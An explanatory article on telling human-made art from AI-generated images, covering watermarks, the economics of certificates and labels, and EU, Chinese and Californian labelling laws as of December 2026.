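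An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is harder to lose because it is in the image itself. Finding one is useful for proving that AI made a picture. A missing watermark does little to prove that a person made it, because the picture may come from a generator that doesn't add one or may have lost the mark through heavy editing.

### Certificates and the temptation to cheat

Sellers can use a certificate to tell buyers that a work is human-made. The weakest kind is a badge that anyone can add to a website. If sellers of AI art can use the badge freely, they will use it as readily as artists do, and buyers will learn to ignore it.

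A certificate needs a real risk of punishment. In the price example, a false one raises the price of an AI-made picture from 40 to 100. If the certifier catches a cheat with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *L*, cheating doesn't pay when:

$$L > 60 \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

A penalty of 60 is enough to deter cheating if checks catch half of all cheats, but it has to be at least 1,140, or 19 times the gain, if they catch only 5%. An established illustrator could easily lose that much in future commissions, but an anonymous seller can avoid the loss by opening a new account. Certificates should therefore work best for artists with a reputation to lose, although those artists need them least.

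Sellers on the stock-image platform had reasons to be honest. They uploaded images repeatedly, so a suspension was costly, and Goldberg and Lam point out that uniform prices limited what anyone could gain by lying. Sellers have a much stronger reason to lie when a gallery or print shop charges more for human-made work.

Certificates also need a definition of "human-made". An illustrator might paint every figure by hand but generate the clouds with AI, or generate twenty rough compositions and then paint one from scratch. A strict definition would exclude both, while a loose one might admit work that buyers consider AI-made. A certificate that states what the artist did is more informative than a yes or no, though fewer buyers will read it.

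The opposite approach is to require labels on AI-made pictures. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 96.1% of photographers in the Association of Photographers' survey wanted such a requirement. In the example, if 80% of AI-made pictures carry an honest label, 83% of the unlabelled pictures are human-made and their price rises from 70 to 90, which is better for artists than having expert buyers.

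But sellers who ignore the rule also get 90, because honest labelling by others has made unlabelled pictures more credible. The closer a labelling system comes to full compliance, the more each remaining cheat can gain, so enforcement has to continue even when most sellers obey.

Wrong labels can also do harm. If a platform mistakenly marks an artist's picture as AI-made, the artist gets 40 instead of the 70 they would get in a market with no labels. A platform that labels automatically therefore needs a quick way for artists to appeal with evidence of how they worked.

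### Labelling law in December 2026

The European Union now requires marks on AI-made pictures, but mostly ones that buyers can't see. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so that grace period has just ended.

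The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. FEDIL also says that content published before the rules applied doesn't need a label. Millions of older AI-made pictures can therefore stay on sale without one.

The Act's duty to tell the public applies to deepfakes, which are images that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. A generated painting of an imaginary meadow is unlikely to count. Even a deepfake needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of the work if it is evidently artistic. So a print shop in Paris can probably sell the meadow without a visible AI label, as long as it doesn't lie about the source. To find out, the buyer would need the digital file and software that reads the mark, which a paper print may not preserve.

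China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. They require providers to put visible labels on AI-generated images that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file data. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn viewers. However, a provider can leave off the visible label if a user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the image, as long as the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A user who then fails to label the image can still pass it off as human-made until a platform or an official checks.

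The United States seems to have no general federal duty to label AI art. The most relevant state law is California's AI Transparency Act, which covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to put a hidden disclosure in their images, give users the option of a visible one and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026 and will require large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to show users the origin data they find in a file. A seller anywhere in the country who advertises a generated picture as hand-painted may be breaking laws against deceptive advertising, but a seller who says nothing about its source faces much less legal risk.

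None of these laws protects artists from a buyer who reads the label and prefers the cheaper picture. Other policies, such as making platforms pay artists for training data, are meant to address that problem but can have unexpected effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform whose customers know exactly what they are choosing. They can buy from one of two artists or prompt the platform's own generator, which is trained on both artists' work.

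If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the weaker artist's sales high enough that she doesn't leave and take her work with her. Once it has to pay, the data income is enough to keep her, so the platform can raise the price of the artists' pictures and steer customers to the generator, leaving her with more income but no sales. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, including a generator that can match each customer's taste exactly. But it is a useful warning that policies to protect artists' incomes may not protect their place in the market.
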